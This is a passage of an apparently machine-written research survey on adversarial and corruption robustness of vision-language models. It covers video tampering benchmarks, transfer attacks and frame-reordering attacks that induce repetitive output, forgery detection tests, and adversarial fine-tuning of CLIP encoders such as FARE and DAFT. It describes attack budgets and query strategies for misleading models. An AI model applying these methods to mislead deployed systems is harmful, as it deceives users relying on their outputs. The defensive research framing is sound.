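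|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.009 | 0.201 | 0.257 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 0.006 | 0.158 | 0.216 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.044 | 0.257 | 0.249 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Aria | 0.721 | 0.779 | 0.782 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.352 | 0.485 | 0.499 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.707 | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.201 | 0.208 |
| VILA1.5-40B | 0.879 | 0.898 | 0.901 | 0.458 | 0.466 |
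| "InternVL2.5-8B" | 0.721 | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.386 | 0.389 |

The last row almost certainly names the wrong model. InternVL2.5-8B scored 0.875 in the main results, and 0.721 is the score of the older InternVL2-8B. The paper treats the model in this row as a high performer, although 0.721 is below its threshold of 0.8 for that group.

Qwen2-VL-7B flagged roughly 25 times as many edited clips when the edit lasted two seconds instead of one, but a third second added little. Frame sampling could produce this pattern. In the 20-second example with eight frames, an edit that starts at 10 seconds misses the frame at 11.25 seconds if it lasts one second but includes it if it lasts two. A third second adds no frame, because the next one is at 13.75 seconds. This explanation is a guess, since the experiment varied the edit's length but not the number of frames.

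The change of question had a much larger effect on the better models. VILA1.5-40B fell from 0.879 to 0.458 with the generic question. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the drop to an increase in false positives, but false positives alone cannot lower the score that far. To score 0.879, a model must flag at least 78% of edited clips. If it still flagged that many but also flagged every untouched video, it would score 0.563. VILA1.5-40B must therefore have missed more edits with the generic question, flagging at most 59% of them. The share of edited clips that Aria flagged fell from at least 56% to at most 16%.

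False alarms make even less sense as an explanation for the near-zero scores of the weakest models. With the generic question, Qwen2-VL-7B answered "yes" for at most about one edited clip in a thousand.

A more natural explanation is that the models need a prompt that specifies what to look for. The standard question nearly describes the edits. Few people who upload a video know which edits to ask about, so the scores with the generic question probably better reflect everyday use. Even that question implies that something may be wrong. The prompts in the summary tests by Cao, Song and colleagues gave no such warning, and the models usually failed to mention whole clips of violent or pornographic material.

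Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the position of an edit matters by placing it after 25%, 50% or 75% of the video. Each of the eight models had the same score at all three positions, to three decimal places. The researchers conclude that the models are insensitive to position. Sampling could partly explain this, because when the number of sampled frames is a multiple of four, all three points lie halfway between two of them, so an edit affects the same number of sampled frames at each position.

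But the edit still changes a different part of the action at each position, so some answers should change. For VILA1.5-40B, a net change of six or seven answers among the 3,487 clips of each kind would move the score by 0.001. Eight models are unlikely to have all stayed within such a narrow margin by chance. A shortcut through the file format would make position irrelevant, but it should also make the length of the edit irrelevant, and length clearly matters. A mistake in the experiment, such as using the same files or results three times, would also explain the figures. The paper's numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so they are poor evidence that position doesn't matter.

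Others could repeat this part of the test. The name of a companion dataset, Hugging Face's *MVTamperBenchStart* (2024), suggests that it contains videos edited at the start, a position the paper excludes.

### Noticing an edit and answering correctly despite it

The questions in MVBench are about the content of its videos. For one clip shown on Hugging Face, the question is which action a person performs, and the correct answer is that they are piling something up. MVTamperBench uses the same clip but replaces this question with the one about tampering, so it does not test whether a model still recognises the action after the edit.

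The paper describes its scores as a measure of robustness, but they measure whether a model reports the tampering. Robustness usually means giving the right answer despite a disturbance. A model that correctly identifies the action despite a one-second blackout is robust in that sense, but it scores zero here if it doesn't mention the blackout. Another model might detect the blackout every time and still misidentify the action.

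This also undermines the paper's explanation of the results by task. Agarwal and colleagues report higher scores on videos from tasks such as episodic reasoning and scene transition than on those from counterfactual inference, action prediction and fine-grained action. They say the harder tasks require more complex reasoning about time, which the edits disrupt. But the models answered the same question about tampering for every video and never performed these tasks, so the differences must come from the footage, for example its length, its subject or how often the scene changes.

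Whether a model needs to tolerate an edit or detect it depends on what the edit does. A student who wants a summary of a lecture needs a model that can cope with a black rectangle briefly covering part of the video. If an intruder has cut himself out of a recording, the model can help only by noticing the cut. In some clips, MVTamperBench may also drop the seconds that show the action an MVBench question is about, in which case even a perfect model could not answer the question from the edited clip.

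A tester could use the released files to measure both abilities together by asking each model the original MVBench question and the tampering question, once with the untouched video and once with each edited copy. This would show how much each edit lowers accuracy, and whether a model that notices the edit also answers more cautiously. The same answers can serve for all comparisons, so this would add about one question per file.

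### Models and edits outside the test

Agarwal and colleagues published the final version in July 2025 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The 45 models they tested all date from 2024 or earlier. They include Qwen2-VL but not Qwen2.5-VL or Qwen3-VL, and no closed models such as GPT-4o or Gemini. The researchers cite cost as the reason for leaving out closed models and those with more than 100 billion parameters. They planned to add three more open models, NVILA, LongVILA and AuroraCap. The results are therefore weak evidence about current products. The sampling problem should also be smaller for newer models that take one or two frames per second.

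The researchers also note that the benchmark has only five kinds of edit and draws on few sources, with no surveillance recordings or user-uploaded videos. Models only have to detect whether a video has been edited, not identify how. Also asking for the type of edit would help expose shortcuts, since a model that reacts to compression could not reliably tell a rotated second of video from a missing one.

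MVTamperBench also leaves out sound, because most of the models considered could not process audio and video together. In a real recording, a cut often interrupts speech or music, so a model that uses the soundtrack might detect a dropped second that is not visible in the frames.

Every edit in MVTamperBench lasts one second and falls in the middle of the video, and the dataset's Hugging Face page recommends using it for training as well as testing. A model trained on these clips could learn to check only the midpoint for the five known types of edit. It would then score well on the benchmark but miss the same edits a few seconds earlier.

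## Other benchmarks of altered images and video

MVTamperBench uses the same simple edits for every model and tests only whether the model can tell that someone has edited the video. Other benchmarks use computed perturbations or accidental damage, or require the model to find the edit. Models often rank differently on tests of accidental damage than on tests of deliberate attack, so a good score on one kind of test is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

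### What the benchmarks alter and ask

Few benchmarks include optimised perturbations. Jiang and colleagues describe two that do, Unicorn and B-AVIBench, both from 2024. For video, *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests 23 models on 30 tasks, two of which use perturbed frames. *VIDEOSTF* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) changes which frames a model receives and in what order, without altering the pixels.

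Several newer benchmarks test whether models recognise images and videos edited or generated with AI. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) includes a case from Dazhong News in which someone submitted a photograph with two parked vehicles edited out as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. *AEGIS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from scientific papers, and *AVFakeBench* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses clips with sound. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model search the web for the original footage, since a clean cut may leave no trace in the file.

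Accidental damage is the subject of a benchmark by Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*.

| Benchmark | Alteration | Question asked | Metric | Models | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTamperBench | Edited: one second of video | Has someone tampered with this? | F1 | 45 open | 2024 |
| Wang and colleagues, adversarial tasks | Optimised: up to 16/255 on key frames | Classify or describe the video | Drop from clean to attacked | 23, five of them closed | 2025 |
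| Xia and colleagues | Edited or generated sound and video | Is it real, and what is forged? | Accuracy, quality of explanation | 11 multimodal, two detectors | 2025 |
| Cao and colleagues | Edited: frames added, removed or reordered | Describe the video | Share of answers that repeat a phrase | 10 open | 2026 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Edited or generated images | Is it real, and where is the edit? | Accuracy, macro-F1, overlap | 25 multimodal, nine detectors, people | 2026 |
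| Yu and colleagues | Edited or partly generated video | What is false? | Share of false points found | Nine multimodal | 2026 |
| *WildAIGC-Bench* | Edited or generated images | Is this made or altered with AI? | Recall, false alarms, balanced accuracy | 14 multimodal, ten detectors | 2026 |
| Saxena and colleagues | Corrupted: 49 kinds | Multiple-choice questions about the image | Loss of accuracy | 11 open | 2026 |

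### A transfer attack on video models

For their adversarial classification task, Wang and colleagues took 100 videos from MVBench and perturbed key frames by up to 16/255. They used MI-CWA, an untargeted attack designed to transfer from a group of surrogate models. Each model classified the clean and the attacked videos. Its score is the average difference over four measures $m$, namely accuracy, precision, recall and F1:

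$$D=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\big(m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{attacked}}\big)$$

A positive score means that the model did worse under attack, and a negative score means that it did better. A separate task measured the loss of accuracy on 200 videos with random noise. The results for five models were:

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Average drop under attack | Drop in accuracy under noise |
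|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52 | 54 | −1.6 | 14.1 |
| Oryx1.5-7B | 43 | 39 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 64 | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 | 50 | 6.5 | 41.9 |
| ShareGPT4Video-8B | 41 | 33 | 7.5 | −2.5 |

With 100 videos, one point of accuracy equals one video. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each lost a net five correct answers, so the difference between 5.2 and 6.5 comes entirely from precision and F1. Recall equals accuracy for every model in the results, so the average counts any change in accuracy twice.

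GPT-4o's net loss of five answers is weak evidence of a real effect. Even if the attack changed only five answers and made them all worse, five changes that were each equally likely to help or hurt would all go the same way one time in 16. Claude 4 Sonnet's net gain of two answers is even weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that its developers may have used adversarial training, but chance explains so small a gain just as well.

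The score also favours models that perform poorly even without the attack, because their results have little room to get worse. Video-ChatGPT-7B has the best score, −4.5, but it classified just one video in 100 correctly both with and without the attack. Only its precision changed, from 15% to 33%.

Using surrogates is realistic for closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude, but it makes comparisons between models less fair. A model that resembles the surrogates will probably show a larger drop than an equally fragile model that doesn't, and a model that samples different frames may receive fewer of the perturbed ones. The test is also too easy for open models, because a real attacker could compute the perturbation on the target model itself. A large drop therefore shows that a model is vulnerable, but a small one may only mean that the perturbation is poorly matched to that model.

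The noise results suggest that the attack was weak. An adversarial perturbation should reduce accuracy more than random noise of the same size, but GPT-4o lost about five times as much accuracy to noise as to the attack, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about eight times as much. Either the noise was much stronger than 16/255 or the attack transferred poorly, and probably both are true.

In a second task, the models described perturbed videos. The attack lowered ShareGPT4Video-8B's score from 43% to 24% and LLaVA-Video-7B's from 66% to 49%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score did not fall, and mPLUG-Owl3-7B's rose by one point, although it had fallen by seven on classification.

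### Reordered frames and repetitive answers

A language model sometimes falls into a loop and writes the same phrase again and again. To measure this, Cao and colleagues collected 10,000 videos of up to three minutes and had ten open models describe them. Their main metric is the share of answers in which any sequence of five tokens occurs more than once:

$$\text{RR}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\Big[\max_{s}\,\text{count}_k(s)>1\Big]$$

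Here $K$ is the number of answers, $s$ runs over all five-token sequences, and $\text{count}_k(s)$ is how often $s$ occurs in answer $k$. This criterion is so easy to meet that a sensible description mentioning "the man in the red shirt" twice would count as repetitive. Cao and colleagues add two measures of how much of an answer is repetition, and they acknowledge that most cases are moderate. Loops that run until the model reaches its output limit occur mostly in the worst models, such as ShareGPT4Video and Molmo2-8B.

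On unaltered videos, ShareGPT4Video repeated itself in up to 91% of answers, Molmo2-8B in 65% to 72%, and Qwen3-VL-8B in 8% to 13%. The researchers then altered each model's input frames by inserting copies of one or two frames, deleting one or two, replacing one or two with copies of others, reversing the order, or shuffling it. With eight frames, these changes raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average repetition rate from 8% to about 17%.

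A control experiment suggests that repetition depends more on the sequence of frames than on damage to them. Replacing two of LLaVA-Video's 32 frames with frames from another video raised repetition from 8% to 17%. Blurring, masking, compressing or adding noise to the same two frames changed it by at most two percentage points.

The last test uses these changes as an attack. The attacker takes a video that the model described normally, applies a random change, queries the model and tries again if the answer is still normal, up to 30 times. The attack succeeded on up to 98% of videos, depending on the model and the kind of change. InternVL3.5-8B repeated itself in only 7% to 9% of its answers on unaltered videos, but the attack made it do so on 28% to 72% of the videos it had described normally. Reversing the video succeeded least often, partly because a video has only one reversed version,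 so the attacker cannot retry.

Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the sampled frames directly, but someone who uploads a file controls only the video that the software samples from. If a model takes 32 frames from a three-minute video, the frames are about 5.6 seconds apart, so the uploader must either know the sampling times or rearrange fairly long stretches. The success rates probably overstate what an uploader who doesn't know the sampling times could achieve.

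Ordinary accuracy tests would not detect repetitive descriptions. The two LLaVA-Video models answered multiple-choice questions about equally well whether or not their descriptions of the same clips were repetitive. Penalising repeated words during generation reduced the repetition, but the descriptions then matched the videos less well.

### Finding edits in scientific images

Zhang and colleagues compare multimodal models with people and with specialised detectors. They took 1,795 real images from biomedical papers, such as charts and microscope pictures, and made 8,210 forgeries with 25 image generators. Of these, 5,395 are entirely generated and 2,815 are real images with an edited region. AEGIS has four tasks:

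1. Decide whether an image is real, partly generated or entirely generated.
2. Decide whether the text in an image has traces of AI generation.
3. Given the caption and a highlighted region, decide whether someone inserted, removed or altered something there.
4. Draw boxes around the edited regions.

The results in percent for people and four of the 25 multimodal models were:

| | Real, partly or entirely generated | AI traces in text | Type of edit | Edited regions found |
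|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44.2 | 76.1 | 68.0 | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.0 | 76.4 | 60.1 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3 | 83.6 | 44.6 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 64.4 | 84.7 | 48.5 | 39.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.4 | 58.8 | 44.8 | 27.4 |

People did better than every model at naming the type of edit, but several models beat them on the first two tasks. The models' lead on those tasks is less impressive than it looks. If the first task uses the whole collection, always answering "entirely generated" would be right 54% of the time, more often than people or GPT-5.1. The option "not sure", which is never the correct answer, also lowers the human score.

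The specialised detectors have a similar problem. They decide only between real and forged, so their accuracy is not comparable with the other scores in the first column. The most accurate, AIDE, reached 79.5%, but 82% of the images are forgeries, so calling every image forged would be more accurate. On macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the real and forged classes, a program that calls everything forged scores 45.1% and AIDE scores 44.7%, so AIDE probably flags almost every image. Another detector, DDA, has a lower accuracy of 74.2% but a macro-F1 of 67.1%, which makes it much more useful to a journal editor.

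*WildAIGC-Bench* avoids this problem by reporting false alarms and balanced accuracy, which gives real and altered images equal weight. A model that gives the same answer for every image therefore has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

The localisation task is too lenient. It counts an image as correct if the predicted area $P$ covers at least half of every edited region $G_i$:

$$\frac{|P\cap G_i|}{|G_i|}\ge 0.5 \quad\text{for every } i$$

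A single box around the entire image always passes. There is a separate penalty for too many boxes but none for boxes that are too large, and Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 tends to draw overly large ones.

The paper uses a stricter measure for the detectors, the overlap of the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area. The best detector, FakeShield, averaged only 30.1%. The paper also gives it an F1 score of 69.1% for the same masks. The two figures can't both be right as defined, because an average overlap of 30.1% allows an average F1 of at most 46.3%. The F1 figure may be higher because it includes the score for untouched pixels, which are easy to get right.

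Blurring, rescaling or compressing the images sharply reduced the detectors' performance but affected the multimodal models much less. A forger might therefore defeat a detector unintentionally by saving a picture as a compressed file. Average accuracy also varied by generator, and was below 50% on images from 11 of the 25 generators and below 30% on images from four of those.

In the benchmark by Xia and colleagues, multimodal models beat two specialised detectors at telling real clips from forged ones, but their performance fell by about 70% on harder tasks such as naming the type of forgery. Part of that fall comes from the larger number of possible answers. There are seven combinations of real, edited and generated sound and video, and if the question offers all of them, random guessing would also score 71% lower than on a yes-or-no question.

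Searching for the original video helps mainly when passages have been cut. In the test by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with web search found 73% of the false points in videos with crucial passages removed, but only 11% to 17% in videos with AI-generated faces, objects or segments. All 222 videos are manipulated, so these figures don't measure how often a model would wrongly flag an unaltered video.

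### Whether resistance to damage predicts resistance to attack

Saxena and colleagues tested models on images altered by blur, noise, weather, compression, rotation and other damage, most of it at three levels of severity, for 133 settings in all. How bad an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's performance. On MMBench, a set of questions about images, a severe change in brightness lowered scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Turning the image upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded kinds of damage at their highest severity. Enlarging the image by resampling lowered scores by up to 34 points.

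Models can answer some questions without the image, so the researchers compare each loss with the benefit of having it:

$$\text{relative error}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{accuracy with damage}}{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{accuracy without the image}}\times100\%$$

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% with clean images and 42.0% with no images, so the images added 48.2 points. Its largest loss was 30.2 points, or 63% of that gain.

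Model rankings differ even between corruption tests. Qwen3-VL-30B had the lowest average relative error of nine models on MMBench, but came seventh on a set of harder, university-level questions. The image adds as little as seven points to a model's accuracy on the harder set, so small random changes can produce large relative errors.

Wang and colleagues ran both tests on the same models, which is the best way to compare the two kinds of robustness. ShareGPT4Video-8B improved slightly with noise but lost the most of the five models under the attack, while Claude 4 Sonnet lost 14 points with noise and none under the attack. The rank correlation for these five is −0.1, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Across all 23 models, the correlation between the benchmark's rankings for unusual input and for adversarial input is 0.16, though the ranking for unusual input also covers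 descriptions of aerial footage. Because the attack is so weak, some of the disagreement is surely due to chance.

Experiments on image encoders show more clearly that a model can handle corrupted images well and still be easy to attack. In *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), the ordinary CLIP encoder handled every kind of corruption better than encoders trained to resist attacks. But LLaVA with ordinary CLIP was the easiest model to attack and had no meaningful resistance to strong attacks.

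Robustness to attacks and robustness to corruption don't always conflict. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that encoders with large-scale adversarial training handled corruption better than other encoders hardened against attacks. A corruption test may therefore help to choose between hardened models, but it can't show whether a model is hardened.

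### What a fixed set of files cannot measure

A failure on a fixed file is real, and anyone with the file can reproduce it. A pass is much weaker evidence, because an attacker who fails with one file can make another. Suppose that a random change to a video has a 4% chance of making a model repeat itself. A benchmark with one altered copy of each video would report a failure rate of 4%. An attacker with 30 independent attempts succeeds with probability

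$$1-(1-0.04)^{30}\approx 0.71$$

which is close to the highest rate that Cao and colleagues found for InternVL3.5-8B. Their attacker is also a poor one, since it picks each change at random and learns nothing from the model's replies.

Files optimised to mislead models become outdated as attacks improve. GPT-4o would still score almost perfectly on a benchmark built from AttackVLM's images, although M-Attack misleads it nearly every time. The selection of files can also favour some models. Yu and colleagues kept only videos whose manipulation Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had failed to detect by visual inspection, so the collection consists of videos that two of the nine models it tests had already got wrong.

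To measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the model, the tester fixes the attacker's resources instead of the test files. The tester states the perturbation budget, the number of queries and what the attacker knows, then runs a new search for attacks against each model and reports how success grows with the number of attempts. This takes far more computation than running every model once on the same stored files.

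## Defence experiments that train the model to resist

Adversarial training gives open multimodal models partial protection against small perturbations. In a 2026 experiment, one adversarially trained version of LLaVA kept almost half of its usual caption score under an attack that left the ordinary version with about 1%. The protection weakens as perturbations grow beyond the size used in training, and the method does not address readable instructions in an image.

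### A maximum inside a minimum

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss on a set of examples. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could make within the perturbation budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training examples. The inner maximization is an ordinary untargeted attack, which PGD solves approximately. Each training step attacks the current model, then changes the weights so that the model does better on the attacked images. Each step needs new attacks because a perturbation that misled the model with its earlier weights may no longer work.

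An ordinary training step computes one gradient, with respect to the weights. Adversarial training with ten steps of PGD first computes ten gradients with respect to the image, so it takes roughly eleven times as much computation. Most researchers therefore don't train a whole multimodal model this way. They take CLIP, which has already learned from 400 million images, and fine-tune only that encoder on attacked images.

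### TeCoA and the trouble with class labels

Mao and colleagues published the first such method for CLIP, TeCoA, in 2023. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding $\phi(x)$ with the embedding $\psi(t_k)$ of a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". TeCoA attacks the image so that CLIP picks the wrong class, then trains the encoder to pick the right one. For an image of class $y$, the loss is

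$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identify two problems with this loss. One is that it uses only the class names of ImageNet, so the encoder may become worse at everything else. In their measurements, TeCoA with a training budget of 2/255 raised CLIP's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 74.9% to 80.2%, but lowered its average on 13 other datasets from 73.1% to 60.0%.

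The other problem is that cosine similarity depends only on a vector's direction, so fine-tuning can make the embeddings longer or shorter without changing the loss. This would not affect CLIP's classifications, but a language model trained on vectors of a certain length might no longer process them correctly.

### FARE keeps the original embeddings

Schlarmann and colleagues propose a method called FARE, which uses the original CLIP encoder as a reference. It makes a copy, attacks the copy, and trains it to give the attacked image the same embedding that the original gives the clean one:

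$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The loss uses neither labels nor text, so any collection of images will do. A small loss also means that the copy's embeddings of clean images stay close to the original's, because the unaltered image is one of the inputs that the maximum covers.

A developer can therefore swap the hardened encoder into an existing model such as LLaVA-1.5, whose connector and language model should keep working without retraining if the encoder produces nearly the same vectors as CLIP. The public hardened encoder would not fit Qwen3-VL, whose own encoder no longer matches the public version. Qwen3-VL's developers could apply FARE to their finished encoder, but the experiments cover only models that use CLIP unchanged.

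The paper also proves that small changes to the embedding cause only small changes in its similarity to any text $t$:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|\phi(x)\|_2,\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2\big)}$$

If the two embeddings differ by 5% of the longer one's length, for example, no similarity can change by more than 0.1. But this bound applies only to the single embedding that CLIP compares with text. LLaVA-1.5 takes 576 other vectors from the encoder. Neither the loss nor the theorem covers these directly, so only an experiment can show how well the swap works.

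Hardening CLIP this way takes about 0.2% as much compute as its original training. The fine-tuning makes two passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, with eleven gradient computations per photograph in each pass, or about 28 million in total. The original training processed 12.8 billion images.

### What the swap achieves

Most of these experiments measure captions by CIDEr, the measure of overlap with human captions from the 2023 attacks on OpenFlamingo. It counts every sequence of one to four words in each caption and gives a sequence more weight if it is rare across the whole collection. "Ferris wheel" therefore counts for much more than "in the". If $g_n(c)$ is the list of weighted counts for sequences of $n$ words in the model's caption $c$, and $s_1,\dots,s_m$ are the human captions, then

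$$\text{CIDEr}(c)\propto\frac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(g_n(c),\,g_n(s_j)\big)$$

Researchers multiply the result by a constant, so good captions of everyday photographs score around 100 or more. The score measures shared wording, so a correct caption in unusual words can score poorly.

Schlarmann and colleagues put five encoders into the same LLaVA-1.5 model with 7 billion parameters and attacked the complete model with full access to its weights. They used 500 images from each collection for the attacks. The table gives CIDEr on COCO and the percentage of correct answers on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs:

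| Encoder (training budget) | COCO, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

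FARE scores higher than TeCoA on captioning, with and without an attack. On question answering, its main advantage is on clean images. Training with a larger perturbation budget gives more protection but lowers the clean scores. OpenFlamingo uses the same CLIP encoder, and replacing it with a robust version also helped, though less. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, OpenFlamingo's COCO score fell from 74.1 on clean images to 22.8 under an attack at 4/255.

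The hardened encoders also made LLaVA much harder to control. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps and was meant to make the model output one of six exact sentences, with 25 images tested per sentence. All 150 attempts succeeded with the original CLIP encoder at both 2/255 and 4/255, while none succeeded with either encoder trained at 4/255. Zero successes in 150 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

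With the new encoder, the attacker could no longer make the model output a chosen sentence, but an untargeted attack at 4/255 still cut FARE's caption score by 60%. The paper's conclusion that stealthy attacks on users through manipulated images are no longer possible is therefore too strong. Someone who wants a model to overlook a person at a loading bay needs only a wrong description, whatever its wording.

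Adversarial images computed against undefended LLaVA barely affected the version with FARE, which scored 105.3 on them, compared with 3.1 for the undefended model. FARE therefore protects against an attacker who doesn't know about the new encoder. But the hardened encoders are public, so an attacker can use one as a surrogate.

### Captions instead of class labels

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, add text to FARE's objective. Their method, DAFT, trains on COCO photographs with full captions, which describe a scene in more detail than a class name. For each attacked image, it compares the image's own caption $t^+$ with $t^-$, the caption closest to the attacked image among the others in a batch of 64:

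$$L_{\text{sem}}=\max\big(\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t^-))-\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\psi(t^+))+0.2,\ 0\big)$$

This loss falls to zero once the correct caption leads by 0.2. The full objective adds FARE's term:

$$L_{\text{DAFT}}=L_{\text{sem}}+0.5\,\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The attack maximises the whole objective with ten steps of PGD at 4/255, and training then minimises it. The text term adds about 2% to FARE's training time per step.

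In one example at 2/255, LLaVA with FARE described a construction crane as a giraffe in front of a building, while LLaVA with DAFT described a crane lifting concrete. The averages differ much less. The researchers retrained all the methods on COCO, so their figures for TeCoA and FARE are not the same as in the previous table. They tested 1,000 examples from each of two caption collections and four question sets:

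| Encoder | Captions, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Questions, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 102.4 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 55.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 26.6 | 20.9 | 12.6 | 43.0 | 26.1 | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| FARE | 82.7 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 18.8 | 48.1 | 29.0 | 23.6 | 15.2 |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 41.5 | 32.7 | 20.6 | 47.5 | 30.1 | 24.5 | 16.6 |

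DAFT gains about two caption points over FARE under attack and loses about two on clean images. Training FARE with a larger perturbation budget can give a similar trade-off. In the earlier experiments, raising the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 gained 9.9 points on COCO under attack at 4/255 and lost 7.5 points on clean images. A fairer test would adjust FARE's budget until both methods have the same clean score, then compare them under attack.

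The large lead over TeCoA is probably due in part to the training data. COCO has only 80 categories, and many of its photographs show several objects, so a single label describes them poorly. At 2/255, TeCoA scored 50.9 on COCO captions after training on ImageNet but 41.3 after training on COCO itself. FARE, which needs no labels, scored about 57 in both papers.

Wang and colleagues also tested each term separately at 2/255. FARE's term alone gave an average caption score of 39.2, and the caption term alone gave 30.1. Combining them gave 41.5, only 2.3 points more than FARE's term alone, so most of the protection comes from the older method. Replacing the captions with class labels reduced the combined score to 26.3, which is 12.9 points below FARE's term alone.

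When $t^-$ was the least similar caption instead of the most similar one, the caption score fell to 6.7, close to that of undefended CLIP. This is hard to explain because, even if such an easy comparison makes the text term useless, FARE's term alone should still give a score of about 39. Either the researchers left FARE's term out of this test or something went wrong.

DAFT's claim to be the first method of its kind to use descriptive captions is also doubtful, because *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) had already proposed fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images with guidance from high-quality text.

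### Robust encoders trained at scale

FARE and DAFT start from an encoder trained without attacks and must repair it with comparatively little data. The alternative is to include attacks from the beginning. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-style model from scratch on attacked images with text from the web. They used attacked images again in instruction tuning, the stage in which a multimodal model learns to answer users' requests. They report that robustness improved on earlier work by about 30% for captions and 20% for questions, with fewer hallucinations. *Robust-LLaVA*, from the same year, also gave LLaVA encoders that had undergone large-scale adversarial training.

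*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* measures what each stage contributes. It first trains LLaVA in the usual way with various robust encoders, then adds attacks to the instruction tuning. The most important encoder is AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as LLaVA's own CLIP encoder and was trained on attacked web images with captions. Its vectors don't match CLIP's, so a developer can't swap it in without training the connector and the language model to use them.

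Training a complete LLaVA for every candidate encoder would be slow, so the study starts with a faster test. It fits a single matrix that maps a robust encoder's vectors onto CLIP's, then measures how well the mapped vectors classify attacked images by matching them to text descriptions. Encoders adversarially trained on web-scale data did much better on this test than those trained only on ImageNet, and they also did better later in LLaVA.

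The averages below cover two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets, with 500 images from each. The columns labelled 4/255 and 8/255 show results under a single 100-step attack. The "strong" columns also have a budget of 8/255, but the attack uses several correct answers and is then repeated at higher numerical precision on the images that survived.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | Strong | Questions, clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | Strong |
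|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, attacks in instruction tuning | 92.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

The single attack is clearly too weak. At 8/255, the undefended model still answered 26% of VQAv2 questions correctly under this attack, but none under the strong attack. The "strong" columns are therefore the reliable ones. In those columns, AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE by 28.5 points on captioning and 11.7 percentage points on question answering. It also does better on clean images.

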